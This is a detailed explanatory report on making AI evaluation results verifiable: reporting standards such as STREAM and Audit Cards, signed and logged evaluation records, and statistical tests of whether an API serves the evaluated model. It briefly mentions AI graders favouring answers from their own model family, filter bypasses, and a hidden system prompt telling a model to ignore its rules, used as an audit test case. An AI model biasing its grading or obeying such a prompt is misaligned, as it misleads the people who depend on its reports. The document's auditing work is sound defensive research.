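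Criterion 3(i) covers the model version and has four parts, A to D. A report must meet the parts of A and B that apply to it to get half a point, and generally C and D as well to get the full point.

Part A requires the report to identify which tested versions were identical to the released model, or to make clear that none was. For Tern 2 the correct entry is "none", but the evaluator could not have known this when it finished in February, because the developer didn't settle on the released version until March. The entry has to be completed later, and only the developer has the information. The most important sentence in the report may therefore depend on the developer's word, unless the evaluator can examine the model again.

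Part B applies because the evaluator tested a version other than the final one. The report must specify which tested versions had all the safeguards planned for release and which had fewer. If Tern 2's February filter was stricter than the released product's, "filter on" would be true but incomplete.

Part C applies when the evaluator didn't test the final version at all. It calls for an estimate of the difference in capability between a tested version and the released one. McCaslin and colleagues accept a brief description in words, because no established method exists for measuring the difference. That requirement is weak, and for Tern 2 it would also address the wrong change, since three weeks of training for helpfulness could make the model much more likely to share its knowledge of crime without altering that knowledge. A better check would be to send 100 of the original requests to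 the released version, once each. If the February version had refused 91 of them and the released version refused 78, the bank would have good reason not to rely on either of the February percentages.

Part D requires labels to stay the same throughout the document. If a system card uses "Tern 2", "the launch candidate" and "our latest model" for two versions, readers have to work out which version each result belongs to.

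STREAM includes example answers for an invented model called Apex 2.7. One gives each tested version a label and a timestamp, and says that one version is identical to the model released on a given date. This would satisfy the criterion, but a customer can't use a timestamp to select a model in an API request. To bind the report to the released model, the evaluator or developer would have to add the snapshot's name and preferably a digest of the weights, ideally in a signed format that software can check.

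### Safeguards, effort and scoring

McCaslin and colleagues say evaluators should ideally test a model both with and without its safeguards. Readers can't assume which version will score higher. On two chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's system card for o1, the version with safeguards scored higher, perhaps because the training that removed the safeguards also harmed the model's abilities.

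A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may mean that the model lacks them or that the evaluator did not try hard enough to elicit them. STREAM therefore requires a list of the prompting methods, tools, scaffolds and sampling strategies used. For full credit, a report also needs details such as the limits on computing time and the settings that control randomness. If the evaluator tried to bypass the safeguards, the report should include a measure of the effort, such as hours spent. Readers would have needed this information to compare the 11% and 32% scores for o3-mini.

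The effect of repeated attempts depends on what the evaluator is looking for. In a test of weapons knowledge, keeping the best of five answers is cautious because it gives a better idea of the worst the model might do. But keeping the safest of three answers in Tern 2's refusal test makes the model look safer than it is, because a criminal who asks three times needs only one useful reply. The evaluator should also count the requests for which at least one of the three attempts produced a useful reply.

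STREAM also asks how many complete runs the evaluator performed and whether the report includes the most worrying score from any testing condition. An evaluator who ran the test four times and published only the best run would reveal this by answering both questions truthfully. An evaluator could still lie, and even a truthful report leaves other ways to select results.

A report should also describe the scoring rules, the graders' qualifications and how often the graders agreed. If another AI model did the grading, the report should identify that model and compare its grades with human grades. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that models can recognise answers from their own family and score them more favourably. The bank would therefore want to know if the developer had used an earlier Tern model to grade Tern 2.

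To earn credit, the developer's own document must include all this information, even if a benchmark's designers have already published some of it elsewhere. Readers then don't have to search for it, and details are less likely to get lost. But the developer is also rewriting the evaluator's account, so the system card should still link to the original report.

STREAM measures only the reporting, so a developer could describe a poor test in full and receive all 28 points. A knowledgeable reader would then at least have enough information to see that the test was poor.

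### Who tested, with what access, and who paid

FrontierMath also shows why a report should disclose who funded a benchmark and who owns its questions. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public on the day the company announced o3's record score. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 questions, and could see the questions and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI acknowledged it should have been more open about the relationship. Readers who thought FrontierMath was a wholly independent test in December lacked the facts they needed to judge the score, although none of this shows that OpenAI misused the questions.

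Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a format that covers such facts. They reviewed 25 works on evaluation and interviewed ten experts, and arrived at six kinds of information that a report should include:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background;
- what they evaluated and for what purpose;
- how they did it;
- what access and resources they had, such as time, money, computing power and versions without safeguards;
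- the integrity of the process, meaning how someone chose the evaluators and who paid them;
- whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and how to report an error.

The evaluators should also justify their choices and set out their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports did reasonably well on what the evaluators tested (an average of 1.25) and how they tested it (1.15), but averaged only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on integrity. Thirteen reports had nothing on access, 17 had nothing on integrity, and none got the top score for either.

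In this sample, outside evaluators were no more forthcoming than developers about how they were chosen and paid. The seven reports by Apollo Research, METR and government AI safety institutes all scored zero for integrity, and the only three reports to score above zero came from Cohere and Google. The scores measure disclosure, so a zero doesn't mean that an evaluator was compromised. The sample is small and nearly two years old, and other readers might have scored some of the reports differently.

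The entry on access matters to the bank because the evaluator's access limits what it could have found. Ten days with an API are enough to count Tern 2's refusals, but may not be enough to discover that a patient user can get past those refusals. The developer's choice of evaluator also matters, because a company that can choose among five evaluators may well choose the most lenient, even if it never interferes with the test.

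Audit Cards also have a place for *obsolescence criteria*, which resemble the expiry conditions that Brundage and colleagues propose. The criteria Staufer and colleagues suggest are substantial further training, changes to parts of the system and use in a new setting. If the February report had included such criteria, three weeks of extra training would have made the result out of date before the developer published it.

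### How much published results leave blank

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) addresses the problem that evaluation results are scattered across system cards, leaderboards, research papers and company blogs. The EvalEval Coalition, a research community of more than 500 people, runs a website that gathers these results into comparable records. Many of the results come from the coalition's sister project, Every Eval Ever, which launched in February 2026 and combines a common data format with a public repository. A record in this format has fields for the test's settings and for whether the evaluator's relationship to the developer is first-party, third-party or collaborative.

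The website keeps first-party and third-party results apart. If Tern 2's developer reported 99.4% on the same test for which the outside evaluator reported 98.2%, the site would show each figure in its own row instead of averaging them. This makes disagreements easy to spot. However, submitters label their own results, so a contractor working under the developer's direction could still enter itself as a third party.

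Each score also comes from a particular test. *Evaluation Cards* gives the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The record shows that this score is the accuracy on the advanced questions in a 500-question version of MATH, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Someone who saw only the claim could easily compare it with a score on different questions.

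Model names are harder to handle because sources may refer to one model as `gpt-4`, `gpt-4-0613` or "OpenAI GPT-4". The website matches such variants to a single identity, which helps people find results but could erase the difference between an alias and a snapshot.

When information is missing, the EvalEval Coalition leaves the field blank and shows the gap to readers rather than estimating it. The coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* calls a blank "a claim intentionally not made", which seems too strong because *Evaluation Cards* allows that evaluators may omit information by choice or because nobody captured it. A blank is good evidence that the record is incomplete, but weaker evidence that the omission was deliberate.

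At the time of the study, the collection held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. It contained 50,461 distinct combinations of a model, a benchmark and a way of measuring performance, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one of the basic details needed to repeat the test. To count as complete, the documentation for an ordinary test has to include only two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. Tests in which a model carries out a task over many steps require three more details, and two of those, the plan for the evaluation and its limits, were missing every time.

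Developers documented their setups less well than third parties did. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs where the collection had results from both, the developers' records contained none of the basic details, while the third-party records contained 16.6% of them on average.

Only 1.8% of all pairs had results from more than one party. Where several organisations had measured the same thing in the same way, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences must be due to chance, which the threshold does not account for. Still, a bank with only one score for Tern 2 should not assume that a second evaluator would get the same score.

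### Leaving something out on purpose

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some details private. A full list of test questions about weapons could help someone build one, and a working method for bypassing a filter helps the people it is meant to stop. Published questions may also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score better on the test without being any safer.

McCaslin and colleagues accept such omissions if the report marks them and indicates what kind of material is missing. One of their examples blacks out the key terms in a test question about modifying a pathogen. The sample answer includes a note that four steps of the procedure, about 600 words, are missing. The example also gives the question's difficulty as the 54th percentile, so readers know it is typical of the test. Staufer and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for evaluators who need privacy,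 in which a report can describe their backgrounds as a group without naming anyone.

When details are too sensitive to publish even in part, STREAM lets the developer use an attestation from an independent third party. The developer shares the withheld material with, for example, a government AI safety institute, and includes the institute's statement in its own report. The developer then loses no credit for keeping the material private.

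The usefulness of such a statement depends on its wording. "The institute has received the withheld requests" shows only that the institute was given a file. The bank would learn more if the institute stated that it had read all 60 withheld requests, found them similar in difficulty to the 440 published ones, and checked the grading of the answers. The report could also include a digest of the withheld file, so that the institute could later confirm that nobody had swapped the requests.

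An evaluation report should let readers distinguish a deliberate omission from a test that nobody ran or a setting that nobody recorded. If the entry for attempts to get round Tern 2's filter is blank, the bank can't tell which of these applies. Writing "not attempted", "attempted, details withheld" or "not recorded" takes hardly more space, and each label would lead the bank to ask the developer a different question.

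## What would a signed evaluation record contain, and how would a model card point to it?

A signed evaluation record would state the main facts of an evaluation report in a form that software can check. Evaluators could use the method programmers already use to make signed claims about software files. The signer identifies a file by its digest, makes a claim of a stated type about it, signs the claim and enters it in a public log.

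### From a file to a log entry

Programmers can also sign a file directly, but SLSA points out that such a signature conveys only one fact, such as "we built this" or "this is safe to install", and the signer and checker must agree beforehand on which one it means. An attestation states the claim explicitly, so one key can sign many different claims.

For the written part, SLSA recommends a format from in-toto, an open-source project on software supply chains. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement lists one or more subjects, each with a digest, and gives the type of claim and usually the claim itself. Names are optional because subjects are "matched purely by digest", so the statement still applies if someone renames the file.

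The signer then places the statement in an envelope. The specification *DSSE Envelope* (2024) defines this as the content, a label for its type, and one or more signatures. Each signature covers both the content and the label, so nobody can pass off a signed document of one type as another.

A signature doesn't show when a record was signed, because the signer chooses the date in it, as Chueayen (2026) notes in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*. An evaluator could sign a record in September and date it April. A *transparency log*, a public record whose entries no one can secretly change or remove, provides outside evidence of the signing time.

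Such a log usually uses a *Merkle tree*. The log's software computes a digest of each entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until a single digest, the *root*, covers the whole log. If someone alters an old entry, the root changes, and anyone who kept the earlier root can detect the change. To show that the log contains an entry, the operator supplies the neighbouring digests on the path from that entry to the root, which a reader can use to recompute the root. In a log of a million entries, there are only about 20 of these digests. A dishonest operator could show different roots to different people, so observers also have to compare the roots they receive.

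Entries in a log can be false, and the log can't reveal a test that the evaluator never entered. An evaluator could also run a test four times and publish only the best run. Requiring a log entry before each run, with the digest of the test questions, would help because everyone could then see the three entries with no published result. The evaluator could still run the test without logging it, but that would break a stated rule.

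### What the digest should cover

A record that covered only the weights file would miss changes to the rest of the configuration. The same gap appears in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. The proposal describes a chain of signed records from the training data through the weights to each answer the model gives. The deployment record in that chain includes the model's name, the digest of its weights, a public key and evidence about the hardware, but has no field for prompts, filters or routing (the choice of which model or server handles a request). If Tern 2's provider loosened a filter in June, every signature in the chain would stay valid.

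Adding more subjects to an in-toto statement does not fully solve this. In-toto's *Validation model* checks one file at a time and rejects the statement only if the file matches none of the subjects. A record that listed the weights, the prompt and the filter as three subjects would therefore pass once the weights matched, even if the filter had changed.

A *manifest*, a short file that lists the digest of each part of the configuration, avoids this problem. The record's only subject is then the manifest's own digest, which changes if any part changes. The manifest should leave out details that don't affect behaviour, so that its digest doesn't change constantly. It can't cover what the customer adds, so if the bank writes its own system prompt for Tern 2, it will have to test the effect of that prompt itself.

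A developer can publish these digests and keep the model secret, since nobody can feasibly work back from a few dozen characters to billions of weights. For models too large to hash conveniently in one piece, Sharif proposes a Merkle tree with one digest for each layer. The published digest is a *commitment*, because the developer can't later produce a different file that matches it. If one of the bank's clients sued over something Tern 2 wrote in May, a court could order the developer to give an expert access to the weights. The expert could then compute the digest and compare it with the one published in April.

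Short files need more care. Chueayen warns that an attacker can recover guessable content by hashing candidates until one matches. If a filter's settings file contained only a threshold from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, an outsider would need at most 101 attempts. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, but then only people who have the string can recompute the digest.

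### A record for Tern 2

The February test covered an earlier version of Tern 2. Suppose the evaluator, a firm called Plover Testing, repeats the test on the released snapshot and sends each request only once. Its signed record might look like this, with each digest cut to eight characters (a full SHA-256 digest has 64).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Manifest for `tern-2-2026-03-10`, digest `c41e07b9` |
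| Parts listed in the manifest | Weights `7d9a52c0`; input filter `52b0e6f4`; routing rules `e8f3119d`; provider's system prompt: none |
| Source of the subject digest | Supplied by the developer; Plover had API access only |
| Type of claim | Refusal test, format version 1 |
| Evaluator | Plover Testing |
| Test set | 500 requests, digest `90ab33f1` |
| Harness | `plover-run` version 3.2.1, digest `1f6c80aa` |
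| Result | 448 of 500 refused (89.6%), one attempt each; 95% interval 86.6% to 92.0% |
| Date of test | 2 April 2026 |
| Full report | Address and digest `d27b94e3` |
| Expiry | 2 October 2026, or earlier if the manifest's digest changes |

The *harness* is the software that sends the requests and records the answers. The record should include the harness version because a different version can change the score, for example by cutting off long answers before grading. The test-set digest would expose any later swap of the questions.

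As the entry on the source of the subject digest shows, Plover's signature does not prove that the digest matches the system it tested. Plover never held the weights or the filter, so it could only copy the digest it received. If the developer supplied the digest of a different manifest, Plover would unknowingly sign it. An evaluator working on the developer's premises could compute the digest itself, and trusted hardware may offer another way to verify it.

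A second organisation could then check the record and sign a shorter statement. SLSA's *Verification summary* defines a format for this, in which a verifier compares a file and its attestations with a written policy and signs a result of "PASSED" or "FAILED". Readers who trust the verifier don't need to see the underlying evidence, so the producer can keep it confidential. For Tern 2, a government institute could read the withheld requests, check Plover's record against its policy and sign a summary that gives the digests of both the record and the policy. The policy's digest matters because 89.6% might pass one institute's threshold and fail another's. According to SLSA, a summary gives no protection if someone, such as a malicious insider, has compromised the verifier.

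### The entry in the system card

Once Plover has signed its record, the developer can revise the system card to include it:

> Plover Testing tested `tern-2-2026-03-10` on 2 April 2026. The model refused 448 of 500 harmful requests (89.6%), with one attempt each. The record is `plover-testing/records/2026-041` (SHA-256 digest `5be2d80c`), and it expires on 2 October 2026.

The address shows the reader where to find the record, and the digest lets the reader detect any change to the file since the developer cited it. A link without a digest leads to whatever file is at the address now. Plover might have corrected a mistake, or the developer might host the file and have quietly replaced it with a more flattering one. OpenAI noted the change when it replaced health scores in its GPT-6 Astra card, but a reader with only a link has to rely on the publisher to disclose changes.

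The digest also helps if the link stops working. If Plover closes its website, anyone who saved the record can show that their copy is the one the card cites. When a verification summary refers to other attestations, SLSA requires a digest for each but only recommends an address. A system card should include both, because there is no settled place to look for such records. SLSA's overview of attestations lists its recommendation for storage and lookup as "TBD".

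### The checks, in order

The bank, or software acting for it, can now check the record. *Validation model* starts with the signature, then moves to the document types and the subject's digest, and leaves the rest to each organisation's policy. SLSA's procedure for summaries has seven required checks, ending with whether the result is good enough. An evaluation record needs a few more checks.

| Check | What a failure means |
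|---|---|
| 1. The file at the address has the digest printed in the system card | Someone has corrected, replaced or damaged the record since the developer cited it |
| 2. The signature matches a key that the bank already trusts as Plover's | Someone altered the record after signing, or someone else signed it |
| 3. The record makes the expected type of claim | The record is genuine but concerns something else, such as a malware scan |
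| 4. The subject's digest matches the current manifest for the snapshot the bank uses | The result belongs to a different configuration |
| 5. The log contains the record and dates it close to the test | Nobody but Plover vouches for the date |
| 6. The record has not expired and Plover has not withdrawn it | The result may once have been sound, but the bank should no longer rely on it |
| 7. The record's result and conditions match the system card | The developer misquoted the result or left out a condition |
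| 8. The result meets the bank's own requirement | The evidence is in order, but the model isn't good enough for the bank |

For the second check, the bank must get Plover's public key from somewhere other than the record. Chueayen explains that a key inside a signed document can show that the document is intact but not who signed it, because a forger can include their own key. The bank also needs a rule about which key may sign for whom. In SLSA's example, GitHub can sign for its own build service but not for Google's deployment service. Likewise, the bank should reject a record in Plover's name that carries only the developer's signature, even if that signature is valid.

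The fourth check would have caught the problem with the February test. A record of that test could have had a valid signature, a timely log entry and an accurate count, but its subject would have been the February manifest, whose digest would not have matched the released version's.

For an API customer, however, a match on the fourth check shows only that the digest in Plover's record agrees with the one the provider publishes, and the customer still has to trust the provider for both.

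### How a record ends

A signature does not expire on its own, so a record stays valid indefinitely unless it contains an expiry condition or something outside it ends its use. A fixed expiry date covers results that become outdated even if the model stays the same. For example, people may find new ways around Tern 2's filter over the summer that a test from April would not include. The other expiry condition, a change in the manifest's digest, covers changes to the model and is easy for software to check.

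Current formats don't handle expiry well. SLSA's verification summary has no expiry field, and version 1.1 made even the time of verification optional. A producer could add an expiry date as an extra field, but SLSA requires software to ignore fields it doesn't recognise, so older tools would still accept an expired record. A format for evaluation records should make the expiry date a required field from the start.

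A signer withdraws a record after finding a mistake in it. Suppose Plover discovers in May that its graders counted some partial answers as refusals. It can't undo its signature or recall every copy of the record, but it can sign a notice that gives the record's digest and the reason for withdrawal, and enter the notice in the same log. The bank then has to check for such notices each time it relies on the record. Someone who could block the bank's access to the log could hide a notice, so Plover might also publish a signed and dated list of withdrawn records every day. If the bank couldn't get a recent list, it would treat the record as unconfirmed.

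If someone steals Plover's signing key, all of Plover's records come into doubt. For the keys that sign a model's answers, Sharif proposes that the provider remove a stolen key from its public list and publish a signed revocation notice. Customers would then have to reject anything signed with that key. Applying that rule to evaluation records would also discard genuine ones signed before the theft. Signatures alone can't distinguish those records from backdated forgeries, but the log can, because a forger in August can't add an entry to the log as it stood in April.

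### What exists already

Signing model files is the most developed part of this system. In April 2025 OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, released version 1.0 of software that can sign models of any format and size. Its signature format lists every file with its digest, and the signature covers the whole list. The format also has room for extra fields, though OpenSSF said support for them was still to come.

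Signers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a public signing service that lets people sign with an existing online identity instead of managing a long-term key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the signature is then recorded in Rekor, Sigstore's public transparency log. To check a signature, the user specifies the expected signer's identity and the service that confirmed that identity, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows.

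Some large publishers have adopted the system. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company signs every model in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF also reports working with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their makers upload them.

These signatures show who published a set of files and whether anyone has changed them since, but they don't cover test results. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a Sigstore project discussion by ralphbean, outlines how more claims could accompany a model. Each claim would be a separate signed statement whose subject is the digest of the whole model, and an evaluation record would fit that design.

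There is no agreed type of claim for AI evaluations. The in-toto maintainers vet claim types for common uses and invite proposals for new ones. pkg.go.dev's *predicates* (2025), which lists the types with code support, includes one for test results but none specific to AI evaluation. The test-result type has fields for the overall result, the configuration, an address, and lists of tests that passed, failed or produced warnings. That suits ordinary software tests, but it has no dedicated field for the number of attempts, the uncertainty or the expiry date. According to Sigstore's *In-Toto Attestations*, its Cosign tool can already sign custom claims, so an evaluator could define a type without waiting for a standard one.

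Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, has a simpler system in which a model's repository can include structured fields for the benchmark, metric and score, so software can easily collect the results. But an ordinary entry is text that the repository's owner can edit, and it doesn't carry the evaluator's signature.

*AI bills of materials* list what went into a model, such as its datasets, base model and software libraries. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. Sharif objects that both record a model's history without cryptographic verification. That is a fair criticism of an unsigned list, but ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, points out that a bill of materials can itself be an in-toto statement, which someone can sign. The design in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* uses a CycloneDX file that includes an evaluation summary and comes with signatures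 and supporting evidence. That file could hold a reference to Plover's record, though the evaluation checks described in the paper are minimal.

The proposals by Sharif and Chueayen are *Internet-Drafts*, not standards. Any individual can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. The March version of Sharif's draft expired on 2 October 2026, and Chueayen's August version runs until February 2027. Sharif's chain has no stage for evaluations, and Chueayen's receipts record only whether a system allowed or blocked a request. The two drafts are useful mainly for working out details such as how to handle key theft and guessable files.

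Companies that sell evaluation tools haven't filled the gap either. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined documents from May 2026 on the tools that Amazon, OpenAI and Google offered customers for testing models themselves. All three tools produced reports, but none cryptographically signed the results. A bank that tested Tern 2 with one of them would therefore get a result it could not prove to anyone else. The finding does not cover the developers' own system cards. OpenAI had scheduled its tool to shut down on 30 November.

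Ansari rates verifiable evaluation results as needing research and development, a category that implies roughly five to ten years. That estimate seems too pessimistic for a plain signature, which Cosign could add to a report today. It is more reasonable for the academic work Ansari cites, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that the reported computation took place.

### Does a signature matter if nobody checks it?

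A sceptic could argue that signing and logging evaluation records adds little in practice. Few people who read a system card will fetch a record, compute its digest and search a log. If nobody does, a false record is as convincing as a true one, and the signature may make it seem more credible than it should. A developer could get much of the benefit by publishing a digest on its website, with no envelope or log.

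The objection is strong when individual readers have to do the checking. A signature that nobody checks at the time won't stop the bank from buying the wrong model, though it has some value in a later dispute because it makes the evaluator's statements harder to deny.

The usual solution in software is an *admission gate*, which automatically checks each new piece of software before it runs and blocks it if the required evidence is missing. Companies can already do this for *containers*, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. Kyverno's *Image validating policy* describes rules that replace a container's movable tag with a fixed digest and check for in-toto attestations of a given type. Nobody has to remember to check, and customers soon tell a supplier if its records are missing.

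*Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes a similar gate for AI models, with three possible decisions: allow, quarantine or block. Suppose a team downloads a model with no signing identity, in a format that can run hidden code when it loads. The gate would quarantine the model and record what was missing, and a person would then decide what to do. The paper includes a plan to test this design but has no results yet, so we don't know how many harmless models the gate would hold up. If few models come with signed evaluation records at first, a strict gate will stop nearly every model, and staff will soon learn to approve exceptions without reading them.

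A gate's usefulness also depends on its rules. According to the manual for GitHub's verification tool, which openSUSE publishes, users can often control what a signed claim contains. A gate that accepted any valid signature would therefore accept a favorable evaluation that the developer wrote and signed itself. The rules have to name the evaluators the bank accepts, the types of claim it needs and the lowest result it will accept.

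The bank never receives Tern 2, so its gate would have to work differently from one for downloaded files. Every morning, the bank's software could fetch the provider's current manifest, compare its digest with the one in Plover's record and check for a withdrawal notice. When the provider loosened the filter in June, the digests would differ, and the software could pause the customer-service assistant or alert staff. This would require providers to publish such manifests. The closest thing Abraham and Bucknall found was Replicate's content hashes.

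## Can an outsider test whether the served model is the evaluated one?

An outsider can test this to some extent without the provider's help, by sending requests to the served model and comparing its answers with the evaluated model's. The comparison usually reveals whether a provider has swapped in a quite different model, but it often misses subtler changes and changes that affect only some requests. Still, it would give the bank a check on Tern 2 that doesn't depend on a digest from the provider.

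Comparing answers one by one doesn't work, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Answers can differ even with the randomness turned off. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 requests this way to several API services and to their own copies of the same two models. The services' outputs never exactly matched the local ones, probably because the hardware and serving software differed.

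Auditors therefore compare distributions of answers. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the evaluated model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) the same probability for the served model. The *null hypothesis* is that *P* = *Q* for the prompts in the test. If the two models' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. If they don't, the auditor has failed to find a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none.

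### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of this kind for models whose weights are public. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a reference copy of the model, with the same settings. The similarity *k* of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). The distance between the two sets is

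*D* = (average *k* within the reference set) + (average *k* within the API set) − 2 × (average *k* between the sets),

where each comparison is between answers to the same prompt.

Suppose two answers from the reference copy agree at 12 positions on average, and two answers from the API also agree at 12, but a reference answer and an API answer agree at only 9. Then *D* = 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the models were identical, all three averages would be about 12 and *D* would be close to zero.

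To find out whether 6 is large, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recompute *D*, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. This threshold would falsely flag an honest provider in about one test in twenty.

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts to have models continue snippets of Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens. With 250 answers from each side, an average of 10 per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). Its power was much lower for distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. When they swapped in a different model altogether, the test always detected the change, except for some close relatives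 in Meta's Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

In the summer of 2024, "Model Equality Testing" tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model served by a particular company. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one model differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

A large distance doesn't necessarily mean worse performance. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. If the bank got an alarm for Tern 2, it would know that the answers had changed, but it would have to repeat the refusal test to learn whether the 89.6% result still held.

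### One answer per prompt

An API provider could easily notice a test that sends the same odd snippets of Wikipedia ten times each, and could then serve the right model for those requests only. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore send each prompt once and take their prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT.

A single answer reveals little about a model's distribution of answers, so the auditor uses their own copy of the model to generate 100 answers to each prompt. The auditor scores every answer by how unlikely its tokens are under that copy, then finds where the API's answer ranks among the 100. If the models are the same, that rank is equally likely to fall anywhere, so the test measures how far the ranks are from an even spread. Over 100 prompts, about 10 of the API's answers should then be in the top tenth. If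 30 are, the served model is probably different.

This test needs only 100 API requests, but it also needs 10,000 answers from the local copy. Zhu and colleagues compared it with Model Equality Testing. They varied the share of requests that went to an altered version of the model from none to all, and averaged each test's statistical power across those shares. For Gemma compressed to 4 bits, the new test averaged 39% and Model Equality Testing averaged 21%. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, both averaged below 10%. Both were much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its rules, and the new test averaged 86% to 90%.

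The new test is also less sensitive to trivial differences. Model Equality Testing flagged one commercial service in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. Once Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

Cai and colleagues found that other software-only methods are also poor at detecting compressed models. Text classifiers, which earlier work had found about 98% accurate at telling different models apart, did no better than chance at distinguishing a model from its 8-bit version. Asking a model what it is may reveal its family, but rarely its size or precision. Compression also barely changed benchmark scores. A large Llama model scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before compression and 77.8% after. Log probabilities, which show how likely each token was under the model, are more sensitive, but the auditor needs a reference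 copy of the model for comparison, and several providers don't release log probabilities. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-only method available to users was both widely applicable and reliable against a determined provider.

A change too small for the test to detect may also be too small to matter on the test's prompts, but it could still matter on others. For example, a model could continue Wikipedia articles exactly as before and still refuse fewer harmful requests. The bank would therefore want some of its test prompts to be close to the ones in Plover's evaluation.

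### Models without a public copy

Both tests are easiest to use on open-weight models, because anyone with enough computing power can run a reference copy. Nobody outside the provider can do that for a closed model like Tern 2. If the bank bought access through a reseller, though, it could use the developer's own API as the reference.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this case. The test uses knowledge-boundary fingerprints (KBF), which rely on facts so obscure that a model barely knows them or consistently gets them wrong. Suppose Tern 2 always says that a minor bridge opened in 1894, when it opened in 1897. Other models may give the right year or a different wrong one, so the answer 1894 is evidence that Tern 2 is responding.

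The auditor asks the official API to propose obscure numerical facts, then asks about each one again under different settings and keeps those with stable answers. The auditor then runs a further round to measure how often the official model disagrees with its own earlier answers. Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with itself on 4.3% of 681 questions. Finally, the auditor sends the same questions to the reseller and raises an alarm if the mismatch rate is significantly higher than a cautious upper estimate of the official model's rate.

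Fang and colleagues tried this on 16 commercial models. The method caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price tier, and gave no false alarms in 16 tests of the genuine model. They then tested 28 endpoints on six resale platforms and flagged seven, six of which were advertised as Claude models. On one platform, answers from the supposed Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the reference on 47.9% of the questions. Once the questions exist, an audit costs about $0.67 even for GPT-6 Astra. A flag doesn't show why the answers differ, so it can't prove that a reseller cheated.

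*Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) reports that about 46% of fingerprint checks failed in an audit of shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that sell access to closed models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three of these services and also found mismatches. It warns that passing the test does not certify faithful serving, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

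The bank buys Tern 2 directly from its developer, so it has no more official version to compare it with. It can only compare the API's current answers with earlier ones, which Gao and colleagues suggest as another use of their test. Plover could save a few hundred answers on 2 April, the day of its refusal test, and publish their digest in its record. In June, the bank could send the same prompts and compare the answers. A significant difference would show that something had changed since the evaluation, but not what.

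This works only if someone saved the answers in April, because nobody can collect them in June. It also assumes that Plover and ordinary customers reached the same configuration in April. The bank could check that by sending the prompts from its own account on the day of the evaluation. If the answers it received differed from Plover's, the provider would need to explain why.

### When an honest provider fails the test

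A test against one reference configuration can flag a provider that has done nothing wrong. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in coding agents, AI systems that read, edit and run software. Their providers may legitimately change the system prompt, the numerical precision or the amount of reasoning while keeping the same model.

Lu and colleagues served an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine configurations that a provider could reasonably use. When they switched reasoning off, Model Equality Testing and the Rank-Based Uniformity Test rejected the genuine model every time. KBF gave no false alarms when its designers varied role prompts, temperatures and background documents, but it rejected the genuine model in 67.5% of Lu and colleagues' audits that used one of the reasoning presets.

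When Lu and colleagues compared their own evidence with only the default configuration, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the average false alarm rate from 24% to 37%. More data makes any real difference easier to detect, including one that the provider was allowed to introduce.

Their solution, CertClaim, starts with a list of permitted configurations. The auditor runs the genuine model in each and records its behaviour on coding tasks, along with its answers to separate test questions. For each configuration *g*, the auditor then computes *p*(*g*), which is small if the service's behaviour would be surprising under *g*. The auditor rejects the provider's claim only if

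max *p*(*g*) ≤ 0.05,

where the maximum is over all the permitted configurations. All the evidence has to fit a single configuration, so a substitute can't pass by resembling one configuration in its coding and another in its answers.

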